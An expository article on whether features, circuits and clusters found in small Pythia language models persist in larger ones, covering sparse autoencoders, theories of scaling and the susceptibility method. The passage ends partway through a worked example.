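# Whether interpretable structure found in small Pythia models persists in larger ones

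## The Pythia models and what it means for structure to persist

Pythia is a family of open language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began releasing in 2023. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order. It built the family for research into how language models work and how they change with size and training.

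Interpretability is the study of which internal parts and patterns in such models produce a given output. Much of this work uses small models because they take little compute to run and have few parts to examine, and researchers hope that the findings carry over to larger ones. Pythia lets them test this directly. A researcher can identify a structure in a small Pythia model, look for it in a larger one, and rule out different training text as the cause of any difference. The structure persists if it also appears in the larger model according to a stated measure. How significant this is depends on the kind of structure and on the measure.

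### What a transformer is made of

Every Pythia model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later interpretability work has adopted. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers modifies these vectors, and an unembedding turns the final vector at each position into scores for the next token. The vector at each position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

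Attention heads and MLP layers do the writing. An attention head moves information between positions: it reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. "Component" means one such part, a single head or a single MLP layer. In Pythia the heads and the MLP of a layer work side by side on the same input, so, leaving out a normalisation step, layer $l$ with $H$ heads turns the stream $x_l$ into

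$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_{l,h}(x_l) + \text{MLP}_l(x_l).$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So the seventeenth number in one model's stream has no counterpart in another's, even if both streams have the same length, and the lengths mostly differ across Pythia sizes. Comparing two models therefore requires a method that doesn't rely on matching coordinates.

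### Features, circuits and clusters

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this token is an apostrophe". Individual neurons are poor candidates for features because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model may represent more features than it has dimensions by using a different direction for each feature, with slight overlap between directions. This works only if few features are active at once.

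A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Given an activation vector $x$, their SAE computes a list of coefficients $c$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

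The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the dictionary of features, and there are usually more of them than $x$ has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. One feature that came out of this fires almost only on apostrophes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the residual stream, the score that fell most was the one for a following "s", as in "let's". Two further apostrophe features cover other contexts, such as the "'ll" in "they'll" and the "'t" in "don't".

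A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a connection as one component reading something that another wrote to the residual stream. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. A "previous-token head" records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of D records C. At the second C, an "induction head" attends to the position that records C and copies the token there, D, into the prediction. The induction head depends on what the previous-token head wrote, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

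A cluster is a group of token-in-context examples that a model responds to in similar ways. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. It measured the model's response by susceptibility, which tracks how each component reacts when one token in one context becomes slightly more common in the data. One cluster contains the tokens h, u, y, o and w used as variable names after a multiplication sign. The asterisk token falls into some clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks Markdown emphasis.

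Clusters are easier to compare across models than features or circuits. A cluster consists of pieces of text, so a researcher can run a larger model on the same pieces and check whether it also responds to them similarly. A feature is a direction in one model's activations, and a circuit is a list of one model's heads and connections. A researcher must first decide what would count as the counterpart of either in a larger model before looking for it.

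### Ten sizes, one training run each

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced models in eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters. According to its GitHub README, EleutherAI later trained two smaller models, 14M and 31M, at the request of alignment researchers who wanted to study how sparse autoencoders scale.

The training text is the Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English writing from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles, program code and Enron emails. Every model uses the same tokenizer, which was fitted to the Pile. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 300 billion tokens in total, slightly less than one pass through the data. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model. One is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step. By step 1,000, models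 of every size have seen the same 2.1 billion tokens. EleutherAI also trained a second set of models at the eight original sizes, using a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

The current Pythia models replace a preliminary release, in which three model sizes used a larger batch than the rest and the two largest followed a different learning-rate schedule. Biderman and colleagues retrained all the models to remove these inconsistencies. The old models remain available under the label "v0".

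| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Heads per layer | Head size | Width of residual stream | Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | about 1.2M | 6 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 10 |
| 31M | about 4.7M | 6 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 10 |
| 70M | 18.9M | 6 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 10 |
| 160M | 85.1M | 12 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 6 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 1B | 806M | 16 | 8 | 256 | 2,048 | 3 |
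| 1.4B | 1.21B | 24 | 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 2.8B | 2.52B | 32 | 32 | 80 | 2,560 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 6.44B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 4,096 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 40 | 128 | 5,120 | 1.2 |

The Pythia models differ in size by more than their names suggest. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, only 18.9 million of that model's 70.4 million parameters are outside the embedding and unembedding. For Pythia-14M, calculating the same count from the matrix dimensions gives a little over one million. Biderman and colleagues recommend using this count for most analyses. By this measure, the largest model is nearly ten thousand times the size of the smallest, compared with about 850 times going by the names.

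Not every dimension grows with model size. Pythia-1B has fewer layers than Pythia-410M (16 against 24) and half as many heads in each, for a total of 128 heads against 384. It is twice as wide, and its heads are the largest in the family. A measure that depends on depth or on the number of heads could therefore drop at 1B because of the model's shape rather than its size. Some pairs of models allow cleaner comparisons. The 31M and 70M models have the same number of layers and heads and the same learning rate, and differ only in width. The 410M and 1.4B models also match in layers and heads, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models, but the learning rate differs within both pairs.

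The models also differ in how they were trained. EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a different number format because the usual one led to a spike in its loss late in training. The models also trained for different lengths of time relative to their size. Every model saw the same 300 billion tokens, which is a lot for a network with one million parameters outside its embeddings. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M models lose accuracy somewhere between step 10,000 and step 100,000, the smallest most of all, while the 410M model does not. Earlier work attributes this decline to a mismatch between the narrow residual stream and the large vocabulary that the output has to cover. Comparisons of final checkpoints may therefore pair a small model that has declined with a larger one that has not.

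The main suite has one training run per size. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, sets both the initial weights and the data order, and models of different widths cannot share initial weights even with the same seed. A difference between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M could therefore come from the particular runs rather than from model size. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues retrained the five smallest sizes with nine more seeds each.

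### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns, and asks what the researcher has learned about other models. Taken literally, as a claim about those numbered heads, the finding cannot generalise. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the same function in the same slot, even if the same architecture is retrained on the same data.

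Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a finding could carry over from one model to another. The minimum is functional correspondence, which means that both models contain components that do the same job, wherever those components are. Ideally, interventions support this by showing that knocking out the components changes both models' behaviour in similar ways. Developmental correspondence means that the components appear at similar points in training, say after two billion tokens, which Pythia's aligned checkpoints make easier to check. Positional correspondence means that the components appear at similar depths, which can be measured in absolute or relative terms when the models differ in size. Layer 4 of Pythia-14M is two thirds of the way up, so its counterpart in the 24-layer Pythia-410M could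 be layer 4 (the same absolute position) or layer 16 (the same relative one).

Relational correspondence means that components connect to each other in the same way in both models. If noun-phrase heads in the small model take their input from previous-token heads, the same should hold in the large one. Configurational correspondence means that the components occupy similar regions of weight space or form similar geometric patterns in the activations. This is the hardest kind to test. Weight matrices differ in shape between Pythia sizes, so a researcher needs a map from one model's space to the other's before comparing them.

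Induction heads do well on this scheme. Trott cites evidence that they occur in models of many sizes, emerge along similar training curves and sit at similar relative depths, and notes that they work with previous-token heads by definition. Trott knew of no configurational test for them. Induction heads are also close to a best case, because copying repeated text helps so directly with predicting the next token that it would be surprising if a model lacked the ability. Trott's own experiment studies a similarly simple mechanism, heads that attend to the preceding token, in retrained Pythia models.

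### Same groupings, same parts, same computation

Claims that a structure persists in a larger model vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the larger model groups the same inputs together. A stronger one is that it uses the same kinds of parts, and the strongest is that it computes the answer in the same way.

A copying task shows the difference between sharing a grouping, sharing kinds of parts, and sharing a computation. If a small and a large Pythia model each respond in one characteristic way to a few hundred passages where the next token completes a repeated sequence, they share a grouping, though different mechanisms may produce the responses. They share kinds of parts if both have previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token, and induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. But the large model could have these heads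 and still do most of its copying by another route. To show that the computation is the same, a researcher has to cut the connection from previous-token heads to induction heads in both models and test whether copying fails in the way the explanation predicts.

Trott's five axes apply mostly to the two stronger claims. A cluster that stays coherent in a larger model shows that the grouping holds there, but that alone doesn't satisfy any of the axes, because it doesn't identify a component in the larger model.

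Even successful interventions leave some doubt about whether a model implements a proposed algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats agreement with the algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, since a model can match the algorithm's behaviour without implementing it. The paper instead tests whether two models share an algorithm by measuring how similar their representations are, without first describing the algorithm. This makes it more important that similarity measures are sound. Conversely, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models had different connections but did the same computation, so a mismatch between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that the models work differently.

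### Shared text as help and as confound

The Pythia models share training text and a tokenizer, which makes these comparisons possible but also creates the main way they can go wrong. Every model splits a sentence into the same tokens, so a researcher can compare two models example by example, and differences in training text cannot explain differences between them. But the examples already resemble one another before any model processes them. Two asterisks that each follow a numeral in a line of algebra are the same token in nearly the same context, so almost any network, trained or not, will respond to them in nearly the same way. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrates this problem in image networks. Two networks with random weights can score as highly similar merely because they process the same inputs, and their score falls well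 below that of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version only after a correction for the similarity of the inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same effect across a wider range of measures. Clusters are plainly exposed to it, since every example ends in the same token in seven of the twelve groups that Gordon and colleagues chose as illustrations. Evidence of persistence therefore needs a null control, a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent, such as an untrained model or a grouping by token alone.

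Model size can also distort the scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. When they calibrated each score against those from random permutations, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared, as did agreement about local distances, but agreement about which examples are near neighbours remained. They compared models of different modalities, such as text and images, so their result doesn't settle anything about Pythia. It is still a reason to trust neighbour-based measures more than global scores when one model's residual stream is forty times as wide as the other's.

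## What theories of scaling predict about larger models

Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones. Their average loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the token that comes next, falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters. There are several theories of why this happens, and each implies something about what happens to a structure as models grow. Under the quantization model, a larger model keeps a smaller one's skills and adds rarer ones. Under the random-lattice account, it also draws finer distinctions within what the smaller model already recognised. Work on superposition, the way features share the dimensions of the residual stream, suggests that a wider stream holds more features, or the same ones with less interference.

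### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more tokens than others, so a well-trained model should learn the most useful ones first. Michaud and colleagues assume that usefulness falls off along the list as a power law, a Zipf distribution like the one that word frequencies follow. Quantum number $k$ then helps on a fraction

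$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens, where the denominator makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose the loss on a token is $b$ before the model has the quantum it needs and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ bit, the first quantum covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%. A model with 10 quanta lacks the relevant one on 5.8% of tokens, so its average loss is 0.058 bits. With 20 quanta the loss is 0.030 bits, and with 100 it is 0.006. Doubling the number of quanta roughly halves the loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the model's size also roughly halves the loss.

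In this derivation, all models learn skills, or quanta, from the same list in the same order, so a small model's quanta are the first part of a larger model's. Pythia-1.4B has about a thousand times as many non-embedding parameters as Pythia-14M, so it should have about a thousand times as many quanta, including all of the smaller model's.

A model can learn a rare skill only if its training text contains enough examples of it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) concludes that parameters and unique text jointly limit the number of quanta, or skills, a model can learn. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so at some size extra parameters should stop adding skills.

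Michaud and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with Zipf-distributed frequencies. As the theory predicts, each task's loss dropped suddenly above some network size, while the average loss fell smoothly. But the networks learned the tasks only roughly in order of frequency, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that the initial weights influenced which tasks a network learned. So even on data made of separate skills by design, a larger network might fail to learn a task that a smaller one learned.

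### Loss on single tokens across Pythia sizes

To see whether real language models behave this way, Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text and recorded the loss on every token. Average loss followed a power law across the six smallest models, but the 6.9B model did not fit the curve. The exponent was about 0.083, so ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 17%.

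The way loss changes with model size varies a great deal between tokens. On some tokens, it stays level over several sizes and then drops at one, while on most it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a token "monogenic" if predicting it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on many. The quantization model can therefore accommodate both abrupt and gradual curves, but this makes it hard to refute from loss curves, because a gradual improvement can always count as several quanta. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They add that the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size, and that perhaps "scaling totally changes what networks learn" instead of adding to it.

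One of the theory's numerical predictions fits Pythia poorly. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, loss should fall as a power law in training steps, with an exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.077 for Pythia. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06.

### Clusters from gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta inside a model. Their method uses gradients. The gradient for one token lists how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each parameter. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, the two gradients should both involve the parameters of that machinery. The method has four steps:

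1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly, leaving out those it could get by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.
2. Compute the gradient for each token over the attention and MLP weights, and scale it to length 1.
3. Turn the angle between each pair of gradients into a similarity score.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the examples into a chosen number of groups (400 in the main example) according to their pairwise similarities.

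Many of the resulting clusters make sense to a reader. In one, the tokens differ but each continues a numbered sequence. But most clusters involve predicting one particular token. Michaud and colleagues read the examples and judged that these usually had more in common than the token, but they had no null control to show how much similarity a shared token produces by itself. They did leave out the embedding and unembedding weights, partly because gradients there may reflect the input and output more than the computation between them.

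The sizes of the clusters offer a weak test of the Zipf assumption. If Pythia's loss exponent reflects the frequencies of its quanta, a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, an error large enough to hide a real disagreement with the prediction or create a false one.

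Comparing gradients takes a lot of compute in large models, so Michaud and colleagues clustered them in only one Pythia model, the 70M, which was then the smallest. Their results across sizes concern only loss, so they don't show which mechanism appeared when loss dropped at 1B, or whether the 160M model treats examples from the same 70M cluster alike. Gordon and colleagues later compared clusters across model sizes, using clusters based on susceptibility.

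### Newer tests of stepwise learning

The best recent evidence that a smooth average loss hides step-like drops on individual tokens comes from outside the Pythia family. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 models of roughly 400M to 6B parameters on 10 billion tokens each and tracked the loss on individual tokens in context. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve, whose centre marks the model size at which most of the drop happens. When they gave every token the same shape of drop and kept only the differences in the model size at which it occurred, they could still reproduce how fast the average loss falls as models grow.

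Wang and colleagues also compared the same tokens across three training runs with different seeds and found that the drops came at similar points in training. This partly addresses the concern about noise in Michaud and colleagues' abrupt curves, although the comparison covers training time, not model size. The result is weaker evidence that skills are indivisible, because an S-shaped curve can be gradual as well as steep, and a good fit to one doesn't show that a skill is either fully present or absent.

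Other papers question the assumption that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model typically adds up separate contributions and leaves out how some skills build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino model", in which loss falls with the same exponent for parameters and for training steps. The paper describes this as closer to published scaling results than the quantization model, which predicts a smaller exponent for steps. In Pythia, however, the exponent for steps is smaller than the exponent for parameters by even more than the quantization model predicts.

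Whichever exponents are right, dependence between skills affects whether structure persists. If rare skills use common ones, a larger model benefits more from keeping the common ones, but it will also connect them to more of the network. A circuit could then persist but look different in a diagram because of its new connections.

### Finer distinctions within known clusters

The quantization model assumes that skills follow a Zipf distribution but doesn't explain why. Brill (2024) derives such a distribution in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Brill represents each possible input as a point on a lattice, a regular grid with many dimensions, and connects neighbouring points when the same rule gives the right output for both. Chains of connected points form clusters, and each cluster corresponds to a quantum. These clusters are in the data, not in a model's responses.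 Brill then assumes that an input's format is unrelated to its meaning, which makes the connections effectively random.

Percolation theory, the branch of physics that deals with randomly connected clusters, predicts the clusters' sizes. In a high-dimensional space, near the threshold where one giant cluster starts to span the whole lattice, the $k$-th largest cluster has a size proportional to $1/k^2$. So the largest is about four times the size of the second and nine times the size of the third.

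A model learns a cluster on the lattice gradually, unlike a quantum, which it learns all at once. The more capacity it devotes to a cluster, the better it approximates the cluster's rule, with diminishing returns. A model that minimises its loss therefore devotes capacity to the largest cluster first, and starts on the next when additional capacity would reduce the loss more there. For a typical network with ReLU activations, Brill's formulas give the cluster of rank $k$ a share of capacity proportional to $1/k$, down to a cut-off below which clusters get none.

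The formulas give a cut-off of about 200 clusters with 1,000 units of capacity and about 1,400 with 10,000 units. Ten times the capacity therefore allows about seven times as many clusters and gives each of the original ones about seven times as much capacity. Under the quantization model, the same growth would allow ten times as many skills and leave the original ones unchanged.

In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) relates a model's features to percolation clusters. These clusters are self-similar (their parts resemble the whole), so a cluster contains subclusters that may contain smaller ones. "Context features" identify which cluster or subcluster an input belongs to, and "component features" locate it within that cluster. As a model grows, it should add context features for new clusters and for finer parts of known ones, and add or modify component features.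 For instance, a small model's cluster of variable names after a multiplication sign might divide into algebra exercises and program code in a larger model.

Brill cites feature splitting as consistent with this account. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that when they trained a larger SAE, a coarse feature from a smaller SAE often became several finer ones. They enlarged only the SAE's dictionary and kept the language model the same. Either the finer distinctions were already in the activations, or the SAE introduced them. A researcher who trains a larger SAE on a larger Pythia model and finds splitting can't tell which of the two increases caused it. A cleaner test uses the same dictionary size on both models and repeats the comparison at several dictionary sizes.

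Tests of the lattice account have so far used simulated data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill tried 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity among simulated clusters, with a predictor that copies the value of the nearest known example. The best divisions were close to the predicted one. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) trained neural networks on simulated clusters with known nested groups. Linear probes, simple readouts trained on a network's activations, recovered the values attached to these groups better than probes trained on the raw input. This suggests that networks can represent such a hierarchy. However, they used one network size per dataset and left feature splitting to future work, so the experiment doesn't test whether larger networks resolve finer groups.

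### Features that share dimensions

Superposition also leads to predictions about size. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in very small networks. The networks represented more extra features as each feature became active more rarely, and the features' directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar toy model to see what happens as width changes. It compresses a list $x$ of $n$ feature activations into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the list:

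$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and $m$ is the width. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features received a direction. Under weak superposition, only the most frequent features have one, and the loss comes from the features left out. A wider network then adds rarer features, much as in the quantization model. Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlap between directions. Widening the network then moves the directions further apart without adding features, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

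Geometry limits how small the overlap can be. Among $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap (the cosine of the angle between two directions) is at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when there are many more directions than dimensions. For the 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, this minimum is 0.088 at the width of Pythia-14M and 0.022 at the width of Pythia-1.4B.

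Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four model families, including Pythia, by treating each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$, as strong superposition predicts. This is good evidence about the output layer, but features in the middle of the network, such as "variable name after a multiplication sign", are not tokens and could behave differently. Nobody has a complete list of these features.

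Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that width alone can carry a toy network from leaving features out to representing all of them. The change comes at a critical width that grows as

$$m^{*} \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active at once, the right-hand side is about 265, to be multiplied by a constant of order one. The corresponding numbers for Pythia are unknown. Its widths run from 128 to 5,120, though, so the smallest models could fall below the critical width and the rest above it. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka (2026) that suggests such a threshold in language models: when narrow models learned to imitate a larger one, their loss stopped improving at a floor if their width was below a critical value of this form.

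When some features are more frequent than others, the rare ones are the last to get a direction. Guo and colleagues also found that a narrow network leaves out some features even when all are equally frequent. In that case the data doesn't determine which features are left out, so they could differ between training runs, and a feature missing from one Pythia model may be missing by chance.

The effects of superposition can also look like the splitting that the lattice account predicts. If two features overlap heavily in a narrow model, an SAE may recover them as one. In a wider model they overlap less, and the SAE may separate them. One feature then appears to have split into two, although both models represented both features.

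### Expected outcomes for clusters, circuits and features

None of these theories predicts where in a network a structure will be. The lattice account is about data and applies to any architecture, and the toy models of superposition have no attention heads or layers of computation. So a circuit that moves to different heads or a different depth in a larger Pythia model is compatible with all of them. Evidence of replacement, or of merging, in which a larger model handles two of a small model's clusters with one broader rule, would be more informative because none of the theories predicts either outcome.

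Some measures can't distinguish between the outcomes the theories predict. Conductance, for example, is the share of a cluster's connections in a similarity graph that lead outside the cluster. If a cluster splits into three parts that remain closer to one another than to other examples, the connections among the parts still count as internal, so conductance stays low, as it would if the cluster had not split. A researcher has to cluster the larger model's responses from scratch to detect the split.

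The table applies each theory to all three kinds of structure, including some that the theory's papers don't cover. The last row shows a possibility that Michaud and colleagues raise against their own model.

| Account | Cluster in a larger model | Circuit in a larger model | Feature in a larger model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | Kept; clusters for rarer skills added | Computation kept, possibly moved | Kept; rarer features added | Common skills merged, replaced or missing |
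| Random lattice | Kept as a group but split into finer parts; new clusters added | No direct prediction | Context features kept and split; component features added or modified | Clusters just as coarse at every size |
| Superposition with some features left out | Kept; rarer clusters added | No direct prediction | Kept in a new direction; rarer features added | Narrow models representing rare features but not common ones |
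| Superposition with all features represented | Kept, with clearer boundaries | Kept, with less interference | Kept with less overlap; may appear to split | Features that exist only above a certain width |
| Scaling changes what models learn | Merged or replaced | Replaced | Replaced | Same computation confirmed by interventions at several sizes |

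## How clusters are found in the 14M model

Gordon and colleagues found their 510 clusters in Pythia-14M's responses to 780,000 examples. Each example is one token, $y$, and the text before it, $x$. They measured the responses by susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference* using a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers.

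### Susceptibility

If the training data contained slightly more copies of one example, slightly different weights would fit it best, and each component would have a little more or less room to vary without harming predictions. Susceptibility measures this change for one component $C$ and one example:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

- $w$ is a setting of the weights, drawn at random from near the trained weights $w^*$.
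- $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w)$ is the loss on the example, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over the data. Their difference is the example's excess loss.
- $\phi_C(w)$ is the component's observable. It equals $L(w) - L(w^*)$, the rise in average loss, when only the weights of $C$ have moved and all others keep their trained values. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe its average as the component's "slack", meaning how far its weights can vary without much effect on the loss.
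- Cov is the covariance over many draws of $w$: the average of the product of the two quantities, minus the product of their averages.

Suppose that in three draws, changes to one head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the excess loss on some token is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The susceptibility is the product of the averages, 0.240, minus the average product, 0.253, which gives −0.013. If the excess loss had been 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, the susceptibility would be +0.013.

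A negative value, which Baker and colleagues call expression, means that changes to the head that harm the model overall also make this token less likely, as expected if the head helps to predict it. A positive value, which they call suppression, means that the same changes make the token more likely, perhaps because the head normally makes a different continuation more likely. They read the signs this way only after subtracting each head's average, because part of the covariance is the same for every example.

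### Drawing nearby weights

The covariance depends on which settings of the weights count as nearby. Gordon and colleagues give each setting the probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big\},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on a sample of text. The first term favours weights that predict well, and the second favours weights close to the trained ones. For Pythia-14M, $n\beta$ is 3, so of two settings at the same distance from $w^*$, one with a loss higher by 1 is about 20 times less likely. The value of $\gamma$ is 300. With the second term alone, each weight would typically lie about 0.06 from its trained value.

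This distribution explains why a covariance can stand in for a change in the data. Mixing a small fraction $h$ of one example into the data changes the average loss from $L$ to $L + h(\ell_{xy} - L)$. Replacing the loss in the exponent and differentiating the average of $\phi_C$ with respect to $h$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C\rangle\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big],$$

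where the angle brackets mean an average over draws. So nobody has to alter the data or retrain the model. One set of draws around the existing weights serves for every example.

The draws come from Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the basic update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

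The gradient $\nabla L_m$, computed on a small batch of text, moves the weights towards better predictions. The $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise $\eta_t$ keeps them from settling in one place. Gordon and colleagues used a variant that also adapts the step size to each weight. They ran four separate chains for Pythia-14M and recorded 100 draws from each, with 55 steps between draws, for a total of 400 draws and about 22,000 steps.

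To measure one component, the sampler moves only that component's weights. Baker and colleagues take the average excess loss from a separate run in which all the weights move, so their estimate isn't exactly a covariance over a single set of draws.

It is uncertain how well these draws represent the trained model. Baker and colleagues say sampling quality is their method's main limitation, since successive draws are correlated and the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only that pull. They didn't test Pythia-14M,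 but if the same happens there, its susceptibilities partly describe damaged versions of the model. The loss term does affect the result, since sampling with plain Gaussian noise instead gives fewer clusters.

### One number per component

Each example gets a vector with one susceptibility per component, which makes 32 entries for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues refer to components as attention heads, but the model has only 24 of those. The other eight entries are probably its six MLP layers, the embedding and the unembedding, because counting the same parts in each of the five larger models they studied gives the number of components they report.

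Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these vectors in the 3M model. The second direction separated the heads in the known induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs they examined. Wang and Murfet then used that direction to reweight the training data. Giving more weight to the tokens most associated with the circuit made it form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect how that model works, and not only which tokens resemble each other.

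Susceptibility differs from the effect of removing a component. When Baker and colleagues compared the two token by token in a sample of heads and datasets, they found almost no correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities carry new information. It also means that a large susceptibility for one head is weak evidence that the prediction depends on that head.

### Modes and the full-stop example

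Gordon and colleagues propose one possible explanation for why two examples have similar vectors. It is based on modes, which are patterns in the data that link a kind of context to a kind of next token. To define modes, they make a table of the probability of every next token after every context and apply singular value decomposition. This breaks the table into a sum of simpler ones, each of which combines a pattern over contexts with a pattern over tokens and has a singular value that measures its strength.

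Their toy example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If the two continuations are equally likely after the third context (the case $a = b = 1/2$), the probabilities are:

| Next token | Capital context | Newline context | Either context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
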